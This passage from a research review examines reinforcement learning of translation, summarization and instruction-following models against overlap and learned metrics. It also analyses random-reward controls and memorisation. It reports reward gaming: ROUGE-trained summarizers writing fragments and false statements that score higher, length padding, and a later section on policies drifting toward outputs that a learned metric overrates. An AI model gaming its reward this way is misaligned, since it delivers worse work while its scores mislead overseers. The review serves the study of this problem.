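In the real translation model, the reference token already ranked first in about two thirds of positions. In about half of the rest, it ranked fourth or lower. If the simulation is a good guide, reinforcement learning would leave those positions, about a sixth of the total, almost unchanged.

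The simulation is pessimistic in two respects. It assumes that only one token is right, although a translator can often choose between several good words. Its rewards are also never negative, so sampling one of the ten mediocre tokens makes that token more likely. Choshen and colleagues noted that REINFORCE converged faster in their simulations when the rewards were centred on zero.

"On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation" tested two rewards on a full German-to-English translation system. Training on BLEU raised the test score from 30.31 to 30.73, and average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, which means the output distribution became more peaked. Training with a constant reward of 1 raised BLEU to 30.72. When a constant was subtracted to make the average reward zero, the system stopped learning, although subtracting a baseline normally helps. The paper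 concludes that the gain from the BLEU reward might come partly from effects such as this peakiness.

It is less clear how peakiness would raise BLEU. If training only sharpened each distribution and kept the tokens in the same order, greedy generation would produce the same translations. Beam search could still choose differently, because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences. But the order did change a little. After training, the reference token ranked first more often and second less often, and the pattern was similar under the constant reward. The stopping rule may also have contributed to the gain. Training continued until BLEU on a separate development set had failed to improve for ten checks in a row, and such a rule can pick out a lucky stretch of random changes.

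### Familiar data and unfamiliar data

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the translation system in the 2019 experiment had little left to learn because its reinforcement learning used the same data as its earlier training. They compared two German-to-English models. One trained on transcribed talks and then continued with reinforcement learning on the same talks. The other had more to gain, because it first trained on a much larger collection, mostly parliamentary proceedings and web text, and then had to adapt to the talks. The table gives BLEU on unseen talks, averaged over three runs, with a beam size of five.

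| Training after the starting model | Talks to talks | Other text to talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU minus the average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No method gained more than 0.6 BLEU on familiar data, but the reward made a large difference on unfamiliar data. There, minimum risk training gained 6.7 points, even though the policy received only scores and never the reference translations. That is about three quarters of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on the references, which reached 29.38 BLEU.

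The constant reward failed in both settings. At the learning rate that the other methods used on unfamiliar data, it made the translations worse, and the 20.35 in the table is just the starting score. At a tenth of that rate, it gained 0.09 BLEU. Yet it increased peakiness more than any other method, raising the average probability of the most likely token by 0.52, and it lowered that of the correct token by 0.12. A BLEU reward with no baseline raised the most likely token's probability by 0.40 and the correct token's by 0.10. So peakiness alone doesn't improve BLEU scores, at least when the starting model is often wrong.

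Negative advantages explain much of the difference between the methods that used BLEU. Without them, training makes even poor translations more likely, and a model adapting to unfamiliar text produces many poor translations. Minimum risk training compares translations of the same sentence, so it also accounts for some sentences being harder than others. However, it scored five samples per sentence while REINFORCE used one, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of the comparison from that of the extra samples.

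Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied exploration directly by changing the sampling temperature τ. The program divides each raw score by τ before computing probabilities. A temperature of 1.2 turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.76 and 0.24, and a temperature of 0.8 turns them into 0.85 and 0.15. On familiar data, training at 1.2 moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, although the simulations had suggested that they would get stuck there.

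BLEU was lower with more exploration. On unfamiliar data without a baseline, it was 23.82 at a sampling temperature of 0.8, 22.62 at the normal temperature of 1, and 21.58 at 1.2. This is likely because sampling at higher temperatures produces worse translations, and without a baseline the policy learns to repeat them. With a baseline, BLEU was 24.86 at 0.95 and 24.53 at 1.05, a smaller difference, but these temperatures were also much closer together.

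The constant reward added 0.41 BLEU in the 2019 experiment but 0.01 in the closest equivalent here, and nobody has established why the two papers differ. Still, the results on unfamiliar data are strong evidence that a BLEU reward can raise BLEU. Neither paper tested whether the translations were better by any other standard.

### Random rewards with large language models

Researchers use random rewards as a control for GRPO because random rewards still produce updates but contain no information about quality. A constant reward would not work as a control, because every advantage would be zero and the policy would not change.

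Chang and colleagues trained language models from Alibaba's Qwen family to follow instructions, with BLEU as the reward. As a control, they kept the same training method, GRPO, but drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. They averaged the scores over four benchmarks on which another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Before training | Random reward | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
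| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 |

About one point of the larger model's ten-point gain appeared without any useful reward. Random rewards made the smaller model worse, so the BLEU reward had to offset that damage as well as improve on the starting model.

After training on BLEU, the 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 7B model 27.1%. Fewer than 1% of the reference texts opened with the word, so BLEU probably did not cause the change. Chang and colleagues suspected that GRPO had amplified a slight tendency from the models' original training. Counting the same opening in the random-reward runs would test that explanation.

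### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

In mathematics, random rewards have produced far larger gains. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, from 49.4%. Rewarding answers at random, each with a probability of one half, raised accuracy by 21.4 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. But Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards.

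Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to use Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, which it worked through without running, and those answers were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models.

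Random rewards give every kind of answer an average advantage of zero, so this does not explain why they should favour code. Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move on one batch of outputs. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024, while a token with a probability of 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping limits decreases for both tokens, so on balance it favours the one that is already likely. In this account, clipping produces an effect similar to the peakiness effect, even though GRPO subtracts a baseline.

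Chen and colleagues disputed this. When they trained the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because random updates cancel out over many steps and a small consistent bias does not. Their training runs, in which accuracy often rose with clipping switched off and sometimes fell with it on, are better evidence. Shao and colleagues had also seen accuracy rise in some runs without clipping and fall in others, depending on the random seed.

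Chen and colleagues argued that random rewards do less harm to strong models because these models write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. This could explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it does not explain an average improvement, because the expected advantage of a correct answer under random rewards is zero for both strong and weak models.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo2. On LiveMathBench, where the researchers found no such signs, training with random rewards improved accuracy only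 slightly.

The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the model learning to work with an unsuitable template.

Memorization cannot fully explain the gains either. Chen and colleagues found gains in a distilled Llama model, trained on a stronger model's answers. This is only a partial counterexample, because they report that both the underlying Llama model and the stronger model had been exposed to MATH-500 problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains from uninformative rewards on two types of reasoning task in another Llama model, which almost never wrote code.

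*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) provides the best evidence against a pure memorization account, using newly generated arithmetic problems. It compares two versions of OLMo2, one saved at the end of its main training on web text and the other shortly into the next stage, which used more task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since only the models differed, they must account for the difference in gains.

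The runs behind those averages varied widely. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across all sixteen runs was only 4.5 points. The other fifteen gained about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards seem to send a model on a random walk that occasionally reaches a useful habit close to what the model already does. The prompt also matters. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

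*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation but wrote that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Even a correct reward is still limited in what it can teach current models. *POPE* (2026) notes that a model rarely samples a successful solution to a hard reasoning problem, and gives that solution a very low probability when it does. One or a few training steps then cannot raise the probability enough.

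### What a control run needs

Before crediting a gain to a metric, researchers need a second run with an uninformative reward but the same starting model, prompts, number of samples and stopping rule. A constant reward is enough for REINFORCE without a baseline. For GRPO, shuffling the real metric scores among the outputs for each prompt would be better than drawing random numbers, because it preserves the spread of rewards within each group. The learning rate needs separate tuning, since a rate that suits an informative reward can ruin a model trained on noise, as happened with the constant reward when the translation model was adapted to talks.

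One run of each kind is not enough. Fifteen of the sixteen OLMo2 runs above showed almost no gain with random rewards, while the other showed a large one. Researchers should compare averages over several seeds and show the individual runs. They should also repeat the comparison on more than one family of models, and on test material written after those models finished their original training.

Simpler changes to the starting model, such as a better prompt or a lower temperature, are also worth testing. If they improve it as much as the reward did, the model has learned little from the metric. Ordinary training on the reference texts is another useful comparison, because a BLEU reward contains information from those texts that a random reward lacks. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training brought Qwen2.5-7B to 40.0. The BLEU reward beat the random reward by 9.3 points but ordinary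 training by only 4.6. The researchers cautioned that the two kinds of training are hard to compare fairly.

Comparing a trained policy with its control requires a measure of quality other than the reward. If a policy trained on BLEU scores higher than its control on BLEU, the reward has worked as a training signal, but the text may be no better to read.

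## When rewarding word overlap improves the text and when it improves only the score

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summarizer with ROUGE as the reward and asked people to read its output. The ROUGE scores rose, but the writing became much worse.

The three Salesforce researchers used about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a reference summary. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the summaries 53. They first trained a model on next-token prediction, then trained two versions from it. One used self-critical training with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and the other combined that reward with the next-token loss.

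For the human test, they picked 100 test articles at random and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. The raters saw each article with the reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

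| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then reward and next-token loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised all three ROUGE scores but lowered readability by 2.58 points and relevance by 0.82, even though ROUGE counts shared content. The combined version kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain, and people rated it slightly above the next-token model for both readability and relevance. The paper gives no margins of error, so those small improvements are much less certain than the large drop in readability. Its abstract mentions the score of 41.16 close to the favourable human ratings, but the score comes from the reward-only model, which raters liked least,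 while the favourable ratings are for the combined version.

One of the sample articles reports that the racing driver Jenson Button could not start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The summary from the reward-only version opens with two sentences copied almost word for word from the article, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It ends with the single word "And". This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the next-token version and 44.00 for the combined one.

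The broken summary also earned points for a false statement. Directly after a sentence about Button, it adds "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", although Button did not race. Nearly all of those words appear in the reference, but in a sentence about Lewis Hamilton. The combined version's summary reads more smoothly but says that Button was someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The raters scored readability and relevance, so their scores do not measure how often either version got its facts wrong.

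### Why ROUGE pays for fragments

Paulus and colleagues report the balanced form of ROUGE, in which precision and recall count equally. If the output has c words, the reference has r words, and their longest common subsequence has M words, balanced ROUGE-L works out as

2M / (c + r)

This formula does not measure grammar or sentence boundaries. The standard ROUGE program also ignores punctuation, so it gives the output "Police. Arrest two. Men after. Robbery." a perfect score against the reference "police arrest two men after robbery".

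An unfinished sentence can also score higher than a finished one. "Police arrest two men" matches four words and scores 8/10, or 0.80. "Police arrest two men after the" breaks off mid-phrase but scores 10/12, or 0.83, because one of its two extra words matches.

More generally, suppose one more word has probability q of extending the match. The expected score becomes 2(M + q) / (c + r + 1), which is an increase if q is greater than M / (c + r), or half the current score. The summaries in this experiment had ROUGE-L scores of 0.35 to 0.39, so an extra word raised the expected score if its chance of matching exceeded a threshold slightly below one in five. Names from the article and common words such as "in" and "and" can often exceed that threshold, whether or not they complete a sentence. Next-token training discourages unfinished endings because reference summaries rarely contain them. Once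 the researchers removed that loss, they were training only on the metric, which does not penalize a summary for ending mid-sentence, as in "Lewis Hamilton has."

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length, often stopping in mid-sentence. The paper gives no explanation, but the same arithmetic may explain it. ROUGE-2 scores were about 0.15, so adding a word raised the expected score if the word had more than about an 8% chance of completing a matching pair. A policy that keeps copying phrases from the article may stay above 8% until the length limit cuts off its last sentence.

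### Gains on one metric and losses on another

A reward based on recall alone does not penalise padding. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2 recall as a reward for generating headlines of up to 15 words, although the reference headlines averaged about 10. Padding may explain why rewarding ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU, while rewarding BLEU raised BLEU and also raised ROUGE-2 by about two thirds as much as rewarding ROUGE-2 did. The average lengths of the generated headlines would help test this explanation, but the paper does not report them.

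In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) compared more rewards on a newer kind of model. The model, IBM's Granite Speech 2B, takes recorded speech and a written question, and answers in text. The researchers trained it on questions about audiobook passages, using reference answers written by another language model. They repeated the training with five string metrics as rewards, three of which appear in the table. The last column gives BERTScore, which none of the runs used as a reward. It compares texts using a neural network's internal representations of their words.

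| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.74 | 51.26 | 53.01 | 91.17 |
| Ordinary training on the references | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 | 94.15 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

Training with any of the rewards improved every metric over the starting model, so a large part of each gain was general. The rest was specific to the rewarded metric, since each reward gave the best result on its own metric. Compared with ordinary training, the ROUGE-L and METEOR rewards lowered BLEU by about three points, and the ROUGE-L reward also lowered METEOR by more than five.

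The BLEU reward had the smallest side effects. It came within 0.6 points of the best ROUGE-L score and within 1.8 of the best METEOR score, and it had the highest BERTScore. This may be because BLEU is harder to raise without improving the text, since it counts runs of up to four words and penalizes padding and brevity. Elmakies and colleagues recommend BLEU because it gave the highest average over six metrics. But that average includes BLEU, and without it the lead over the METEOR reward falls from 1.9 points to 0.8.

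The same researchers trained the model to translate spoken English into written German. A BLEU reward raised BLEU from 29.06 to 31.47, and ordinary training raised it to 30.50. For a larger version with 8 billion parameters, the reward raised BLEU from 32.48 to 35.08, while ordinary training lowered it to 31.62. In both tasks, all the metrics compare the output with the same reference texts, and the study includes no human ratings, so the answers may have become better or only closer to the style of the references.

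### Human ratings of translations

Google collected human ratings for its 2016 translation system, which it had trained on a mixture of next-token loss and an overlap reward. People fluent in English and French rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), seeing four translations of each sentence side by side.

| Translations | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
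| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.81 BLEU and left the human rating almost unchanged. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one had added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At the same rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would have raised the rating by 0.14 points. The researchers gave three possible reasons for the lack of improvement in the rating: the sample was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's own translation data.

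Part of the BLEU gain was also available without reinforcement learning. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. The researchers then adjusted the search so that it no longer favoured short translations or skipped parts of the source sentence. This raised the original model's score to 31.4 and that of the one trained with reinforcement learning to 32.2, reducing the advantage of reinforcement learning from 1.7 points to 0.8. Much of what the policy learned from the reward was probably to translate the whole sentence at a suitable length. That does improve the translations, but adjusting the search achieved most of the same improvement.

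### Optimizing ROUGE harder

The results so far compare models before and after training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) instead varied the strength of the optimization. The experiments used Reddit posts, with the posters' own short summaries as references.

The experiment used best-of-N sampling instead of reinforcement learning. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the reference summaries with supervised learning, wrote N summaries of each post. A program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and people compared it with the reference summary. Increasing N optimizes ROUGE harder, since the best of 2,048 summaries almost always scores higher than the best of 8. The model stays the same, which avoids the instabilities of training.

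Human preference for the chosen summaries rose at first and then declined as N grew, even though the ROUGE scores kept rising. The researchers ran the same comparison with several reward models trained on people's choices between summaries. With these models, preference peaked at a substantially higher level and after more optimization.

This result probably applies to reinforcement learning too, at least roughly. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning against a reward model gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but they did not make this comparison for ROUGE. The reinforcement learning policy had also moved further from the starting model by the time it reached a given reward, so using reinforcement learning to optimize ROUGE could do more damage that ROUGE does not measure.

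### Agreement in grammar correction

Grammar correction provides better evidence for overlap rewards. In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017) trained a network on 720,000 sentences, mostly written by learners of English, paired with corrections. After next-token training, they continued with REINFORCE. They sampled 20 corrections per sentence and used their mean reward as the baseline.

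The reward was the grammar-correction version of GLEU. It resembles BLEU, but it subtracts from the count of matches when an output contains a run of words that is in the uncorrected sentence but not in the reference. Leaving an error in place therefore lowers the score more than it would under BLEU.

Workers on Mechanical Turk ranked five versions of a sentence at a time. The versions came from six correction systems, a human corrector and the original writer. TrueSkill, an algorithm that infers ratings from many partial rankings, turned these rankings into one human score for each source.

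| Test data | Human score | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | −0.760 | 40.54 |
| Next-token training | −0.110 | 52.75 |
| Reinforcement learning on GLEU | 0.111 | 53.98 |
| Human corrections | 1.565 | 62.37 |

The reinforcement learning system ranked higher than the next-token system in both human judgments and GLEU scores, on the test data and on separate development data. The human and GLEU rankings of all eight sources were identical on the development data but differed for some of the older systems on the test data. The older system that people liked least there had a GLEU score of 50.13, while another system they preferred scored 44.85.

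The gain was about an eighth of the gap between the next-token system and human corrections. The comparison slightly favours reinforcement learning, because that system received up to 1.2 million updates in total and the next-token system up to 900,000. The reward also did not prevent changes of meaning. A learner had written "Fish firming uses the lots of special products", probably meaning fish farming. The reinforcement learning system changed the subject to "Fish shops", corrected the verb to match, and left "the lots" as it was.

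### BLEU as a reward for instruction following

In 2025, Chang and colleagues tried BLEU on a task that seemed much less suitable, training language models to follow all kinds of written instructions. They had already found that BLEU agreed with chatbot users' choices almost as often as two reward models did. BLEU agreed 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model with 8 billion parameters and 77.6% for the one with 27 billion. The 77.6% figure comes from section 2.2 of their paper, which describes the experiment, but the introduction gives it as 75.6%.

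The researchers drew 50,000 training prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. People wrote about 45% of the reference answers, and language models wrote the rest. Before training, the researchers ran each model on all the prompts and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then applied GRPO with eight answers per prompt, using either BLEU or the smaller reward model as the reward. For comparison, they also gave the same models ordinary training on the reference answers.

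The table shows averages over four benchmarks, on which another language model judged the answers. One pass of ordinary training takes far fewer steps than one pass of GRPO, so Chang and colleagues also ran ordinary training for as many steps as GRPO, or about nine passes through the data.

| Model | Before | Ordinary training, one pass | Ordinary training, equal steps | BLEU reward | Reward model |
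|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

For the 7B Qwen model, BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model, and for Llama it did slightly better. This is a striking result for a formula from 2002 that takes a few thousandths of a second to compute. But when ordinary training ran for the same number of steps, the BLEU reward no longer had an advantage over it for either Qwen model, and for the 3B model it was 3.9 points behind. Both methods use the same reference answers, so the results show that a model can learn useful information from those answers through a BLEU reward, but not that it learns more than it would through ordinary training.

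Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 120 prompts. They had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. Each model had a characteristic opening ("Certainly!" or "Sure!"), so these were removed first. One co-author rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

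The paper concludes that the two models are equally good, but these percentages count ties as wins for the BLEU-trained model. The second judge preferred the reward model's answer outright in the remaining 47.5% of cases, so the BLEU-trained model could have had as many outright wins only if there were few ties. The judges agreed only moderately, but neither judge's ratings showed a breakdown like the one in the 2017 news summaries.

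The BLEU-trained model did better than the reward-model version on VeriScore, an automatic tool that extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks each against web search results. It scored 89.0 to the other's 87.0 on questions that call for long factual answers, and 54.2 to 50.5 on questions about history. On short questions about current facts, the two models scored nearly the same.

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that does not answer the question. When asked for the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model answered that the person was Kane Tanaka of Japan, but gave a wrong date of birth and did not state her age. It still earned credit for saying that she had lived through the First World War.

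The size of the improvement depended heavily on choosing hard prompts. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 after training on the hardest ones, 40.7 on a random selection and 38.8 on prompts of medium difficulty. Training on the easiest prompts left it at 33.4, slightly below its starting score of 34.3. Training with the reward model was not sensitive to the selection in the same way, and gave almost the same result whether BLEU or the reward model itself had picked the hard prompts.

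One explanation is that hard prompts are the ones where the untrained model fails to do what the user asked. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, partly in Korean. Any reference headline shares more words with a real attempt than with that exercise, so BLEU correctly scores the attempt higher. On easy prompts, all eight answers may already be reasonable, in which case their BLEU scores differ mainly because of wording. GRPO turns even these small differences into advantages as large as those it computes from large differences.

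BLEU worked worst for mathematics when Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers into six subjects. It came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because one can write the same result in many ways. A wrong answer that matches the reference except for the final number can also outscore a correct one that uses a different method. The training prompts were mostly writing tasks, so the benchmark averages do not show how well a BLEU reward would work for mathematics.

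### Reference texts as a ceiling

These experiments differ in ways that nobody has tested one at a time, so any explanation of why some succeeded is partly guesswork. One likely factor is the quality of the reference texts. The output with a perfect overlap score is the reference itself, so a policy that closely optimizes this reward can end up no better than its references.

For CNN and Daily Mail articles, that ceiling is low. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate summaries of these articles from 1 to 7. The reference summaries averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of each article averaged 6.23. Part of the difference came from length, but after a statistical correction for length, the first three sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68.

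The researchers examined 20 cases in which people had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were originally highlights on the news sites, for readers who had already seen the headline. Poor references limit what a high ROUGE score on these articles can mean. But they do not explain the fragments in the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, because the next-token model in that experiment learned from the same texts and wrote far more readable summaries.

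Chang and colleagues tested different references for the same 1,000 hard prompts, again with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the reference answers | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Gemini was one of the strongest models on the list, but its answers were the least useful as references and barely changed Qwen's performance, probably because of their length. They averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 in training. Against a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 300-token answer by 0.29 and that of a 512-token answer by 0.73. The reward therefore strongly favors answers that run up to the limit, whatever the question.

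A metric's agreement with users on finished answers is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Using several references did not help training the way it had helped BLEU agree with users. Five sources together gave a lower average than the Tulu 3 references alone. Across the five language models that supplied references, the correlation between agreement with users and the benchmark average after training was only 0.34. The paper calls this moderately strong, but with five data points it is weak evidence of any relationship. Adding the reward model's score to BLEU improved agreement with users over either alone, but as a reward the combination gave an average of 43.9, below BLEU's 45.3.

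### The starting model and the range of good answers

A reward has to rank outputs from a single policy, which becomes harder as the policy improves. Stiennon and colleagues showed people pairs of summaries by the same model and counted how often ROUGE gave a higher score to the one people preferred. For models that had received only ordinary training, ROUGE scores matched people's choices about 57% of the time. A simple measure of copying from the original post did equally well, and two people agreed with each other about 69% of the time. For a model trained on human preferences, which wrote better summaries, the match between ROUGE and people fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

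BLEU's 74.2% comes from an easier test than scoring answers during training. In Chatbot Arena, two different chatbots wrote the answers in each pair, and Chang and colleagues left out pairs that users had called a tie. In training, the eight answers being compared come from one policy and are likely to be more alike. BLEU therefore probably worked for the Qwen models because they started out writing fluently but often ignoring the instruction, a failure that overlap with a reference is enough to detect. Google's translation system had already been trained until it stopped improving, and its translations probably differed too subtly for word overlap to rank them reliably.

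The starting model can also be too weak. Llama-3.1-8B could barely follow instructions at first, so Chang and colleagues gave it ordinary training on all 50,000 prompts before applying GRPO. The BLEU reward then added 3.1 points, compared with 10.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the Qwen models did worse with the same preparation, so it does not always help.

Overlap rewards should suit tasks with few good answers, and they do suit grammar correction, where a good correction keeps most of the learner's words and there are only so many ways to fix the rest. But when there is exactly one right answer, ordinary training may leave little for a reward to improve. Elmakies and colleagues saw only minor gains from their method on speech transcription. They expected larger gains on translation and open questions, where sampling can produce several valid outputs.

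On the creative tasks in one benchmark, BLEU training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 51.3 to 66.7, almost as high as the 67.2 from training with a reward model and well above the 60.4 from one pass of ordinary training. The untrained model's failures again probably explain the gain. Creative writing allows the most good answers, so a single reference story seems a poor standard for choosing between two good stories, but it can still teach a model to write a story when someone asks for one. Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the same model scored 74.4, so BLEU training left plenty of room for improvement.

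### How long to train

If overlap rewards mainly correct large failures, most of their benefit should come early. The BLEU results are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after one pass through the 1,000 hardest prompts and 44.6 after one pass through the 5,000 hardest, so five times as much training brought no further gain. The larger set also contained easier prompts, which may have reduced the benefit.

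The best-of-N experiment showed that human preference can fall while ROUGE continues to rise, so ROUGE cannot be used to decide when to stop, even when it is measured on validation data. Paulus and colleagues rated only their finished models, so it is unclear whether the reward-only version wrote better text earlier in training, before its sentences broke down. Finding out would require human ratings of outputs saved at several points during training.

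## Learned metrics as rewards, and text unlike the data they were fitted to

Learned metrics can give credit to a good paraphrase that string metrics score at zero. But they are fitted to human ratings of only some kinds of text, and reinforcement learning can lead a policy to write other kinds.

### Fitting a network to human ratings

PrefBERT, a small metric for long answers, is a simple example. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built it from a language model with 150 million parameters and about 19,000 rated answers. Each example consists of a reference answer, another answer to the same question, and a rating s from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the rating to r = (s − 1)/4, so a 4 becomes 0.75. The network reads both answers as one string and represents them as a list of numbers, h. A final layer turns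 h into a predicted rating:

r̂ = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are parameters, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of (r̂ − r)². If the network predicts 0.60 for an answer rated 0.75, the squared error for that example is 0.0225. After training, r̂ can serve as a reward. The network's input does not include the question, so it can detect an irrelevant answer only by comparing the answer with the reference.

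Translation metrics work in a similar way. COMET encodes the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and predicts a human rating from all three. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), its training ratings come from past contests at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference. For some ratings, people place each translation on a continuous scale, and for others, called MQM, they mark individual errors. BLEURT compares the translation only with the reference. COMETKiwi needs only the source and the translation, an approach called quality estimation. Google's MetricX works with or without a reference.

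Developers usually test a metric on rated texts held out from its training data. These texts tend to come from the same systems and raters as the training texts, so high agreement with the raters shows only that the metric can rate more text of the same kind. Suppose one text in 2,000 ends with a certain phrase and the metric is wrong about all of them. This lowers its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. If a policy then learns to end most of its outputs with that phrase, the metric will be wrong about most of the policy's outputs.

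### How training amplifies a metric's errors

Suppose a metric correctly gives a policy's ordinary outputs a score of 0.6, but gives 0.9 to another kind of output that deserves 0.2. If the policy writes the overrated kind 1% of the time before reinforcement learning, its average reward is 0.603 and its average quality is 0.596, so the metric looks accurate.

Training samples both kinds and makes the overrated kind more likely. If p is the probability of the overrated kind, REINFORCE changes the difference between the two kinds' raw scores by an average of p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.6), before scaling by the learning rate. That is 0.003 when p is 1% and 0.075 when p is 50%, so a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly. By the time half the outputs are overrated, the average reward has risen to 0.75 and the average quality has fallen to 0.40.

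The policy's new samples are now variations on outputs that raters rarely or never saw, so the metric may score them too high or too low. These errors do not cancel out, because training reinforces the samples that score too high. Each round of training can therefore increase the covariate shift by moving the policy toward kinds of text that were even rarer in the metric's training data.

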